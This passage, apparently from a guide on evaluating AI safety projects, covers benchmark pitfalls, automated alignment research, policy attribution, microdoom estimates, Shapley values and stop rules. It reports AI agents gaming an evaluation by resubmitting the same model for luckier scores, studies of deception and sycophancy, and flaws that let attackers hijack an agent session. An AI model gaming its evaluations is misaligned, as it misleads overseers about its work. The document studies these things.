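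Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, is their clearest example. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. A concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that every benchmark that disagrees with others on the same concept is bad.

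They also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. A team that tracks only harmful requests could get a perfect score by making its model refuse everything.

A real benchmark has rewarded this kind of empty strategy. R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and say which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what happens if a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches all of the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its warnings are right, because that is the share of records labelled unsafe:

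F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models tested, even though all five have some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. A founder can catch this problem in minutes by adding a few trivial strategies to the comparison, such as always refusing or always raising the alarm.

Checking whether a score tracks capability takes more models than a small team might expect. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks when they tested seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

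### Failures that somebody else picked

A method may also work only on the examples its inventors had in mind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took several precautions against this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy, they gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduce the fault in a small language model. Human researchers can also use the study's scoring system.

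For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

Share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed, found by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. Suppose one method closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 30% on each. The first has the higher ordinary average, 40% against 30%, but its geometric mean is zero, so the second scores higher. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

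Each fault had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose between the best few methods, which slightly inflates the winner's hidden score. They therefore ran a final test that had played no part in the choice, using Petri, an automated audit that puts models through adversarial conversations. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

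The best of many attempts can look good by chance. Each search produced about 150 scored methods. If all 150 did nothing and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the best would still seem to gain about 8 points. The researchers' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. A human team that reruns an experiment until it looks good is doing much the same thing. The agents had to write down each method before they saw its result, and a human team could easily do the same.

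These precautions still don't show how a method handles a fault that its developers never thought of. Chen and colleagues chose all ten faults, and each hidden benchmark tests the same fault as the visible ones. They say that some dangerous faults may have no benchmark because they are new or rare. In a separate experiment, one Claude model trained an early version of another and brought it close to the released version's alignment score, 65% against 72%. But the first model was trying to improve the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

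A founder could go further by finalizing a method, then asking three outside researchers who doubt it to choose two faults each. She should agree in advance to publish all six results.

### What *X-Risk Analysis* asks

A method can pass all these tests and still address a fault that has little to do with existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a guide to help researchers examine that connection. It borrows from safety engineering, and it amounts to asking a project the following questions:

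- Which source of danger, or hazard, does the work address?
- Does it make the hazard less severe, reduce people's exposure to it, or make them less vulnerable?
- Does it concern the AI system, the organisation that runs it, or society as a whole?
- If it doesn't fix a particular fault, which background condition does it improve?
- Does it improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?

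Hendrycks and Mazeika use the risk of a car crash to explain the second question. Driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces vulnerability. They write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, and the formula isn't meant to be filled in with numbers.

The fourth question is partly an objection to chains like the one for the evaluation tool. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to demand that all work reduce risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many causes that feed into each other. These causes include background conditions such as an organisation's attitude to safety, pressure from competitors, and the cost of adding safety features. A cheap way to monitor AI models might prevent accidents that nobody could have described in advance,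 but it would get no credit under a strict chain.

The exemption is reasonable but easy to abuse, since almost any project can claim to improve safety culture. Researchers answering the questions judge for themselves how likely the hazard is, how much the project reduces it, and whether somebody else would have done the same work, so the founders of a useless project could give nearly the same answers as the founders of a useful one.

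Founders can reduce this problem by naming a background condition they can observe. Suppose a tool cuts the time needed for a safety test from 40 hours to 4. If developers then run ten times as many tests, the time saved has changed what they do. If they run the same number as before, the tool has saved them work, which has some value, but they are no more likely to discover a danger.

### Counting changed decisions

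Download counts are a poor guide even to the number of users. If one company's automated system rebuilds its software 50 times a day and downloads a package each time, that company accounts for 1,500 downloads in 30 days, possibly without anyone there looking at the results.

A tool project could keep a list of decisions that changed because of its tool, since a tool may be installed ten thousand times without changing any. Each entry should give the date, what the developer planned to do, what it did instead, and who can confirm this.

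An example of a good entry comes from September 2025, when OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

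The evidence for crediting CAISI is the order of events, the close match between the flaws and the fixes, and OpenAI's statement that it hadn't known about the flaws. This is fairly convincing, because a company gains little by admitting that outsiders found flaws in its product, though OpenAI does benefit from seeming cooperative. Its engineers might have found the same flaws a month later, so CAISI can claim credit for an earlier fix and perhaps for preventing attacks in the meantime. None of this shows whether fixing the two flaws made an existential catastrophe less likely.

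Most changes are harder to attribute to the tool, because the developer was already thinking about them. The tool's makers can ask the person responsible for a release to write down her plan before she sees the results. If she writes "release on Monday" and then delays the release to fix a problem the tool found, the written plan is much better evidence than her recollection six months later. If the results only confirm her plan, the list should say so. A good test will often find nothing wrong, and a team that counts only changes will be tempted to exaggerate small problems.

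Where a tool affects many small decisions, a developer could run an experiment. For example, it could show a monitor's alerts on a random half of its low-stakes coding tasks and hide them on the other half. Suppose a serious mistake reaches users in 10% of the tasks without alerts and 6% of the tasks with them. By the formula behind the 141 million histories, detecting that difference reliably would take about 720 tasks in each group, which a large developer might complete in a week. It would be reckless to hide alerts on dangerous tasks.

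### A law whose audits start in 2028

Policy groups often treat a new law as the finish line. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires audits of AI developers. But the requirement doesn't start until 2028, so the signature can't yet have produced an audit under the law. The path from the first draft to safer behaviour looks roughly like this:

| Step | What would show it | Position in October 2026 |
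|---|---|---|
| The bill requires audits | The text of the bill | Done |
| The bill becomes law | The governor's signature | Done |
| Developers prepare | New staff, procedures or contracts with auditors | Founders can check now |
| Auditors examine developers | Completed audits | Not required until 2028 |
| Developers behave differently | A fault fixed or a release delayed because of an audit | Too early to know |

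A group that worked on the bill can truthfully report that it helped to pass a law, which counts as adoption in the impact equation. The law could still fail at any later step. Legislators might amend it before 2028. Auditors might check only that the right documents exist, much as BP's auditors concentrated on whether required systems existed. Developers might also ignore what the auditors say.

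Before 2028, the group can record what developers already do. If a company has hired outside auditors every year since 2026, an audit in 2028 isn't evidence that the law worked. The group could also follow a few developers that the law doesn't cover. If both sets of companies start using auditors at the same time, something other than SB 315 may have caused the change.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

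A company can also drop a promise after a group has counted it as a success. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

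The pledge can no longer be counted as a permanent gain. It may still have led Anthropic to build safeguards sooner while it was in force, but a founder who wanted credit for the pledge would need to find examples of this.

Founders can account in advance for the chance that a company will drop a promise. If that chance is 20% each year, the promise has about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even that is probably too optimistic, because companies are most likely to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A pledge to pause requires nothing of a company until there is a reason to pause, so several years without such a reason are weak evidence that the company would keep the pledge. A law is harder to withdraw than a voluntary policy, but its drafters should still check each year whether it is in force and being enforced.

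### Who put the clause in the bill?

Even if a law changes a developer's behaviour, a policy group that wants credit still has to show that it influenced the law. A list of 40 meetings with officials doesn't show this, since the officials may have just been polite or already agreed with the group.

Political scientists use process tracing to find out why a single event happened when they can't run an experiment. They write down the rival explanations, work out what documents and memories each would have left behind, and look for them. Suppose a group says it persuaded a senator's staff to add an audit clause to a bill. The staff might instead have thought of the clause themselves, copied it from another state, or added it because a company asked.

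Suppose an investigator starts by giving the group's claim a 20% chance of being true. She then finds two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause first appears in a draft written after the meeting | 95% | 40% | 37% |
| The clause repeats an odd phrase from the group's memo | 50% | 2% | 94% |

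The date of the draft is what political scientists call a hoop test. The claim has to pass it to remain plausible, but many false claims would pass too. If a draft from before the meeting had already contained the clause, the probability would have fallen from 20% to 2%. The odd phrase is a smoking gun, because it is hard to explain unless the claim is true. If the investigator hadn't found it, the probability would have fallen only from 37% to 23%, since staff often rewrite what they borrow.

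The numbers are invented, and she should try to prove herself wrong before trusting the 94%. Suppose she searches beyond the group's own files and finds the same odd phrase in an older bill from another state. The staff might have copied it from there, so the chance of finding the phrase even if the claim is false might be 40% instead of 2%. The probability that the claim is true then drops from 94% to 43%.

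If the investigator asks an official in an interview whether the group's memo was helpful, the official will probably say yes. She should instead ask where the clause came from and see whether the official mentions the group. She should also interview people who opposed the clause, since they have no reason to flatter the group. A lobbyist's complaint that the memo ruined months of work is better evidence than a friendly senator's praise. Ideally, the group shouldn't choose the investigator or the people she interviews.

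This work is much easier if the group saves each public draft with its date and, before a meeting, writes down what it will ask for and what it expects to happen if it doesn't ask. Two years later, the staff may have changed jobs and nobody may remember which draft came first.

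## Can a project's effect be estimated in units of existential risk?

Suppose one group got an audit clause into a state law, and a fellowship brought 20 new researchers into AI safety. A donor who can support only one of them next year can't tell which lowers existential risk more by comparing a clause with a head count. Some people therefore estimate each project's effect as a change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. These estimates are calculated from stated assumptions rather than measured, so their accuracy depends on those assumptions.

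### Microdooms and basis points

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 living people on average. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used microdooms to value careers in AI safety, with three simple models that all assume a risk from AI above 20%:

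| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points | 10 |
| Diminishing returns | A field of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points, and each newcomer adds less than the last | 49 |
| Unequal workers | The present 350 people lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of it | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |

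The writer concluded that every extra professional averts at least one microdoom. But in all three models, the writer assumes that the field can lower the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points, then divides that reduction among its members. If the assumed reduction in the linear model were 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, each person would avert a tenth of a microdoom.

A commenter pointed out that microdooms measure total risk over all time, so the number a project averts also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a project cuts this decade's risk from 5% to 4%. If the danger then ends, the project has averted 10,000 microdooms. If each remaining decade of the next thousand years carries a 5% risk, it has averted only about 62, because humanity would probably be lost later anyway.

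People have mostly used basis points of existential risk to discuss how much to pay for reducing it. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a forum user called Linch asked how much effective altruists should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Linch was comfortable with about $100 million if the estimate was solid, and leaned against paying $1 billion. In 2022, Linch added that these figures were off the cuff and worried that people would base large decisions on them. Other answers ranged from $25 million to more than $70 billion.

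Part of that gap arose because people were answering different questions. Nuño Sempere, who gave the $70 billion answer, later separated them in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned. One question is how much it is worth to prevent a catastrophe, and the other is how cheaply a donor can buy a reduction in risk. Sempere would pay $6,000 for good headphones if he had no choice, for example, but he can get excellent ones for under $500. He argues that only the second question matters for donors choosing between existential risk projects. He suggested funding a project enthusiastically if it costs less than about $5.4 million per basis point, and rejecting it above about $3 billion.

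### How far can ten microdooms stretch?

Suppose the total existential risk is 10%, and doubling a field of 1,000 people would avert 5% of that risk. A new project adds the equivalent of two people. Its effect is:

Microdooms = total risk × share averted by doubling × (people added ÷ field size) × 1,000,000

0.10 × 0.05 × (2 ÷ 1,000) × 1,000,000 = 10

Every input is open to dispute. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were:

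| Input | First guess | Range | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10% | 1% to 50% | 1 to 50 |
| Share averted by doubling | 5% | 0.1% to 20% | 0.2 to 40 |
| Field size | 1,000 | 10,000 to 300 | 1 to 33 |
| People added | 2 | 0.2 to 20 | 1 to 100 |

For total risk, 1% is close to the superforecasters' average in the conditional trees study, and 50% is the 75th percentile of answers at the 2026 summit. The range for field size comes from *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, where Sempere also guesses that the AI safety community has lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, which is 0.1% to 20% of a 10% risk. The number of people added could be 0.2 if 90% of the work would have happened anyway, or 20 if the project attracts someone exceptional.

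The project averts 0.0002 microdooms if every input is at its worst and about 6,700 if every input is at its best. These estimates span more than seven orders of magnitude, even though none of the input values is absurd.

All four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the result has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.014 and 93 microdooms. That is still a range of almost four orders of magnitude. The median is about 1.2 microdooms, so the first guess of 10 was fairly optimistic. The average is about 30 times the median because a few very favourable combinations pull it up. Someone who wants to maximise expected impact should use the average, but it depends most on the scenarios that the estimator knows least about.

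Sempere's own model has the same problem in a more extreme form. For technical AI safety research, he calculated a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. The median was about $27 million but the mean was about $94 billion, presumably because the field achieved almost nothing for its money in some simulations. SoGive's editor thought several of his inputs might be wrong and suggested, for example, that the community might have lowered the risk by more than he assumed.

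These ranges are too wide for many funding decisions. At $100 million per basis point, a microdoom is worth $1 million, so the invented project is worth between $14,000 and $93 million. If a donor is considering a $500,000 grant, the project could be worth far more than the grant or only a small fraction of it.

The formula also assumes linear returns, so two people achieve exactly 0.2% of what 1,000 newcomers would. If each doubling of the field instead averts the same amount of risk, the next two people avert about 14 microdooms rather than 10. That difference is negligible compared with the others. The assumption matters more if research needs a minimum team size, since two people might then achieve nothing, or if someone applies a figure from a field of 1,000 people to one of 10,000.

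The range so far includes only positive numbers, but the law on AI training could backfire. A fund manager valued the attempt to pass it at 0.04 percentage points, or 400 microdooms. The manager said that companies might capture the new regulator, which could turn a one-point reduction in risk into a five-point increase. If the chance of that is 20%, the attempt is worth −80 microdooms. The estimate stays positive only if the chance is below about 17%.

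### Are the smaller questions easier?

The formula follows an early online calculator, which two effective altruists built because one of them had no good way to estimate the probability that joining the AI safety community would avert a catastrophe. The user instead estimates three things: the total risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do; the size of the safety community by the time such AI exists; and the fraction of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert. The calculator then works out one person's share of the risk averted.

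The builders expected the answer to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested comparing it with 1 in 10 billion, because fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence humanity has over the future. A career much less likely than that to avert a catastrophe would be a poor use of one person's share. This is a very low bar, since a single microdoom is 10,000 times as large.

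One commenter said that instead of being confused about the original question, they were now confused about the total risk and the effect of doubling the community. One of the builders agreed that both were hard, but found it much easier to intuit a reasonable range for them.

Another commenter objected that early researchers are worth more than late ones, because some work has to happen in sequence. The builder guessed that this would change the result by less than a factor of ten, since a field that ends up larger was probably larger earlier too.

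The commenters' doubt is justified for the effect of doubling the field, which nobody has observed and which has the widest range of the three in the table. But someone can measure the size of the field by going through the organisations and counting. Splitting the question shows which part an afternoon's research could improve, though it doesn't make the whole question answerable.

### Comparing projects with one another

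Relative valuation compares projects with each other, so nobody has to estimate how much each one changes the risk of catastrophe. Experts say how many times as valuable one project is as another, and an evaluator uses their answers to place all the projects on one scale. The comparisons can also reveal contradictions. An expert who thinks project A is three times as valuable as B, and B four times as valuable as C, should think A is 12 times as valuable as C. If they say five times when asked directly, at least one of their answers needs more thought.

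In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine large grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some researchers valued the grants by two methods, and for some grants the same person's two 90% ranges didn't overlap. Sempere also gave the researchers a briefing on the grants, and later thought it might have influenced their answers. He recommends relative estimates for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but would model a project's steps explicitly before an important decision.

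Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, ran a larger survey in 2024 and published it as *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. He asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various goods in a common unit: one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. He received 61 responses and discarded 11, mostly because people had failed a comprehension question. The ratios that commenters quoted from his results imply these median values:

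| Good | Worth in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good video explainer | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| Better safety policy at one big AI company, by 5 points | 20 |
| Better US AI policy, by 5 points | 65 |

Respondents also compared the value of researchers with that of money given to a good grantmaker, and their median value for one researcher was $125,000. At that rate, improving US policy by 5 points was worth about $8.1 million. A commenter with a policy background thought this was far too low, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading developers. Another commenter replied that influential think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement.

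Respondents may have had different improvements in mind. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* defined a 5-point improvement as moving the centre of the possible US policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, ranked by the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. A respondent who expects policy to be much the same whatever happens would value that shift very little.

The researcher unit was unclear too. A commenter who seemed to work at MATS said that a place there cost only a fifth to a quarter of $100,000, the rounded value that Alexander used. That difference may not justify expanding MATS. Another commenter replied that the next person admitted is usually worse than the median, and that others have already paid for much of each fellow's training. The MATS commenter also guessed that the impact of even very sharp people differs by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, a median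 for "one researcher" is a poor guide to any particular researcher's impact.

The results still improve on one person's guess. Alexander found that weighting people by experience barely changed the medians, and another commenter found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too. But the respondents all read the same blog, so they could share a mistake. The ranking also can't show whether the top project lowers existential risk at all. Converting the scale into microdooms requires a direct estimate for at least one item on it, and that estimate would be uncertain.

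### Looking back at old grants

A funder can also return to projects it paid for and see what became of them. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the Long-Term Future Fund had made them:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
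| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six of the unclear grants had done well, the share would be 74%. Sempere relied mainly on brief internet searches. When he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

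These ratings measure how projects performed against expectations rather than how much they changed the risk. For example, in an independent review two years after a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, Sempere rated it more successful than expected because Miles's videos had gone from about 20,000 views each to an average of 107,000. He acknowledged that it mattered more whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, but this was still uncertain, so he relied on view counts.

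Funders who review their own grants have an incentive to judge them generously. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* asks for donations and argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value. Its example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 through Manifund in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. The $160 million isn't yet evidence of lower risk, because it reflects another funder's expectations about future work. Manifund is right, though, that one great success can make up for many failures, and the early grant may well have been decisive.

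Some projects change so much that their original aim no longer fits. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that set out to build software for checking drug trial designs. The team made its method about ten million times more efficient, then switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. The verdict on that grant depends on whether the reviewer judges the plan or the people, and a funder should decide which to judge before reading the update.

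### Why is there no GiveWell for existential risk?

GiveWell recommends global health charities to donors using published cost-effectiveness estimates. Existential risk work has no established equivalent. Participants in *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* offered several practical reasons. A few large funders supply most of the money, so fewer small donors need advice. Projects change so quickly that reviews go out of date, and people in the field are often friends, which discourages blunt criticism. One participant stopped publishing a long yearly review of AI safety organisations because the work was painful and it was never clear how many people it helped.

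Several people have tried more recently. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes about 20 hours of work with Manifund that narrowed more than 50 organisations to 13 non-profits working on the safety of superintelligent systems. Six of the 13 were openly seeking donations, but the writer didn't know how to rank those six. The blogger Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, assesses organisations by his own judgement and tells donors to give where they have local knowledge that others lack. GiveWiki, an earlier site, ranked projects by the track records of their donors, but only 36 people had imported theirs.

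According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the organisation doesn't evaluate individual charities but will probably evaluate the new Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to review.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, written by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch and published in August 2026, is the most quantitative recent attempt. It describes how the company's AI forecaster assessed 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels. The forecaster estimated the probability that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action based on the project's work. For the evaluation group Transluce, a frontier developer or government AI safety institute had to document using Transluce's tools in an official model evaluation, and ordinary citations didn't count.

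With no grant from the donor, the forecaster gave one journalism project a 78% chance of being cited in two official government proceedings. The chance rose to 79% with $50,000 and 81% with the full $171,000. If these forecasts are right, the donor would pay about $5.7 million for each additional success with the full grant, even though the project will probably succeed. Comparing forecasts with and without a grant is a good way to separate a project's prospects from the donor's effect on them. However, nobody can yet check whether the forecaster can reliably detect a three-point difference, and the forecasts are about costly adoption rather than existential risk.

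### When two projects claim the same microdooms

An evaluator who adds up separate estimates can count the same benefit twice. Suppose one team builds a test for dangerous AI behaviour and another passes a law that makes developers act on the results. Together they avert 10 microdooms, but neither would avert any alone. Each team's counterfactual impact is therefore 10 microdooms, and the two figures add up to 20.

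The double counting can waste money. If 10 microdooms are worth $10 million and each project costs $6 million, two donors who each count the full $10 million will both pay, spending a total of $12 million on something worth $10 million.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommended a method from game theory for dividing the credit between projects. To find a project's Shapley value, an evaluator imagines the projects being added one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what that project contributes across the orders. In the example, the test contributes nothing if it comes first and 10 microdooms if it comes second, so its value is 5 microdooms. The law's value is also 5, and neither project is worth $6 million on that basis.

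The shares need not be equal. If developers would use the test a little without the law, it might avert 2 microdooms alone:

| Order | Added by the test | Added by the law |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 2 | 8 |
| Law first | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 6 | 4 |

Counterfactual impact can also give too little credit. If either project alone would avert all 10 microdooms, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of 5. The early work on human feedback may have been a case like this, since each AI company could say that the others would have done it anyway. Sempere lists attractive properties of Shapley values, including that the shares always add up to the total and that a project that never adds anything gets no credit.

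Shapley values are better for dividing credit than for making every decision. Suppose, in the first example, that the law has already passed and its donors can't get their money back. Paying $6 million for the test now adds the full 10 microdooms, so a donor should pay, although the test's Shapley value is only 5. Counterfactual impact is the right measure when everyone else's choices are fixed, but it misleads when several donors are still deciding and each treats the others' choices as settled.

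Calculating Shapley values also requires an estimate for every combination of projects. Two projects have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and the roughly 150 organisations that Kidd counted have about 10⁴⁵. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* therefore calls Shapley values even more impossible than randomised trials for existential risk. As a crude substitute, it suggests reducing a project's estimate in proportion to the number of other people or steps its success requires.

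### Is a bad estimate better than none?

Critics reasonably worry about false precision. An estimate of "ten microdooms" sounds like a measurement even if the plausible range runs from a hundredth of a microdoom to a hundred, and stating that range would make clear that the estimate is a guess. A participant in *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* thought such figures could help grantmakers clarify their intuitions but would mislead donors who knew less about the subject.

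A donor could miss an ambiguity in the fund manager's estimate for a year of research by an average MATS fellow. The manager assumed that 3,000 years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was 50% of what humanity needed for an "existential win". This gives 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.6 microdooms per year of research. The critic asked what the 50% meant. It could mean that solving alignment would halve the risk from AI, or that solving alignment was half of the work needed to remove the risk.

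Founders can also choose inputs that make their project look better, and because small errors compound, they can inflate the estimate without making any single input look suspicious. An evaluator can limit this by using the same total risk, field size and effect of doubling the field for every project. Those inputs then cancel out when comparing two projects that both work by adding researchers. If one adds the equivalent of two people and the other six, the second does three times as much good, whatever the total risk is. Quality-adjusted research years use the same idea. This method doesn't help an evaluator compare a fellowship with a law, because a law lowers the risk in a different way.

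Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, raised a deeper objection in 2011. He argued that people should combine a rough estimate with what they expected beforehand, and that the rougher the estimate, the less it should move them. Suppose a donor expects a typical project to avert 0.1 microdooms, give or take a factor of 10, and a founder calculates that theirs would avert 10. The donor should settle on about 1 microdoom if such calculations are typically wrong by a factor of 10, and about 0.25 if they are typically wrong by a factor of 100. Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make this adjustment with a formula. Nobody can check old estimates against averted catastrophes, so nobody knows how wrong such estimates typically are.

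The manager argued that even such rough estimates are better than nothing, and that ten hours of work on each could narrow the uncertainty considerably. The critic agreed with the first claim but doubted the second. The first is the stronger argument, because a funder who chooses a law over a fellowship has implicitly judged that the law does more good for the money. That judgement relies on guesses about the same things, and is just as likely as an explicit estimate to suit the funder's preferences. Other people can find mistakes in the guesses only if the funder states them.

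The critic could question the 50% only because the manager had written it down. The written estimates also show how large the errors would have to be to change the ranking. The law's 400 microdooms are 250 times the fellow's 1.6, so both figures would have to be wrong by a factor of about 16, in opposite directions, to reverse the order. But the campaign for the law would lose its advantage if it cost as much as 250 fellow-years, or if the law had a one-in-six chance of backfiring as badly as the manager feared.

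Some of the inputs can be tested. If a fund gives each of a hundred proposed laws a 4% chance of passing, about four should pass, and within a few years the fund could find out whether its guesses were accurate. It would have no similar way to check its guess that passing one of these laws lowers existential risk by a percentage point.

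## How much measuring is worth a founder's time, and what should make them stop?

Measurement takes time founders could spend on the project. They should measure only if the results would change what they do next often enough to justify that time.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a team thinks its project has a 70% chance of working, which would be worth 1, and a 30% chance of being useless, which would be worth 0. The team could instead drop it and start something new worth 0.7 on average. If the team doesn't first check whether the project works, continuing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 on average, the same as switching.

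Now suppose a check takes 5% of the team's time, detects half of useless projects and wrongly stops 10% of good ones:

- Good project, continued: 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.630
- Good project, wrongly stopped: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.049
- Useless project, detected: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105
- Useless project, missed: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0 = 0

These add up to 0.784, or about 0.745 after subtracting 5% for the time spent checking. If the check detects only a fifth of useless projects, the result is about 0.685, so the team would have done better not to check. The check has to detect about 28% of useless projects to break even.

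The original check is worth up to 11% of the team's time. Even a perfectly accurate check would be worth only 23%.

The value of the alternative matters as much as the quality of the check. With the original check, measuring is worthwhile only if the alternative project's value is between about 0.49 and 0.76. Below that range, the team gains too little by stopping, and above it, the team should switch without checking. A founder without an alternative in mind should therefore spend the first few hours looking for one.

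The timing of the check also matters. If the team waits until the project is half over, the expected value is only about 0.705, because half the time is already gone.

A second check adds almost nothing. A project that passes the first check has an 81% chance of being good. Repeating the check raises the expected value from 0.8077 to 0.8082, even if the two checks' errors are unrelated.

All these inputs are invented, and the detection rate is the one a founder is least likely to know. A founder can roughly estimate it by asking what the check would have shown for a few older projects that most people now consider useless. If the check would have passed nearly all of them, the founder can skip it.

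### Writing the stop rule first

A stop rule specifies in advance what result would make the founders change or end the project. It needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a decision that follows.

Founders should write down what would make them stop before the data arrive, because afterwards they can nearly always find something that went well. If a useless project has six indicators, each with an independent 15% chance of looking good by luck, at least one will look good 62% of the time. A founder who had picked one indicator beforehand would be fooled only 15% of the time.

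Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* describes an incubator that missed its target but could easily have looked successful from its participants' feedback and output. Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran Refine to produce researchers with their own radically different ideas about alignment. All five participants in the first cohort said they would highly recommend it and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and they published about 25 posts. But two were pursuing ideas close to established ones, one was still developing a research direction, one had turned to field-building and one needed more training. The organiser scored the programme 0 out of 5 against the original target and didn't plan another cohort.

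Five people are too few for that score to prove much. If a good version of Refine turned 20% of participants into such researchers, it would still score 0 out of 5 about a third of the time. Refine also seems to have had a target but no rule for when to stop, since the organiser gave other reasons for ending it. His reasons were that MATS was already training alignment researchers well and that he thought his own research was more neglected. Having a target did keep him from treating the participants' praise as success.

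A founder can choose the date by asking how long a good project might go without a visible result. Suppose a working evaluation tool changes an average of three decisions a year at a developer, at random times, while polite staff credit a useless tool with one change every two years. Stopping if no changes are reported in the first six months would end 78% of useless tools, but also 22% of working ones. Waiting a year would end fewer useless tools, 61%, but only 5% of working ones.

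### What made projects close

A few founders have published their reasons for closing a project or changing its course. Some cited evidence about the project's effect, while others cited mostly financial evidence.

Søren Elverlin's *Retrospective Lessons from the Failed Alignment Startup* (2023) describes his team's plan to automate office work with the language model GPT-3 in exchange for data useful to alignment research. He put in about $55,000 and, in November 2021, gave the start-up a 20% chance of success. An early client paid $1,300 a month and was very satisfied, but the work produced none of the data the team wanted.

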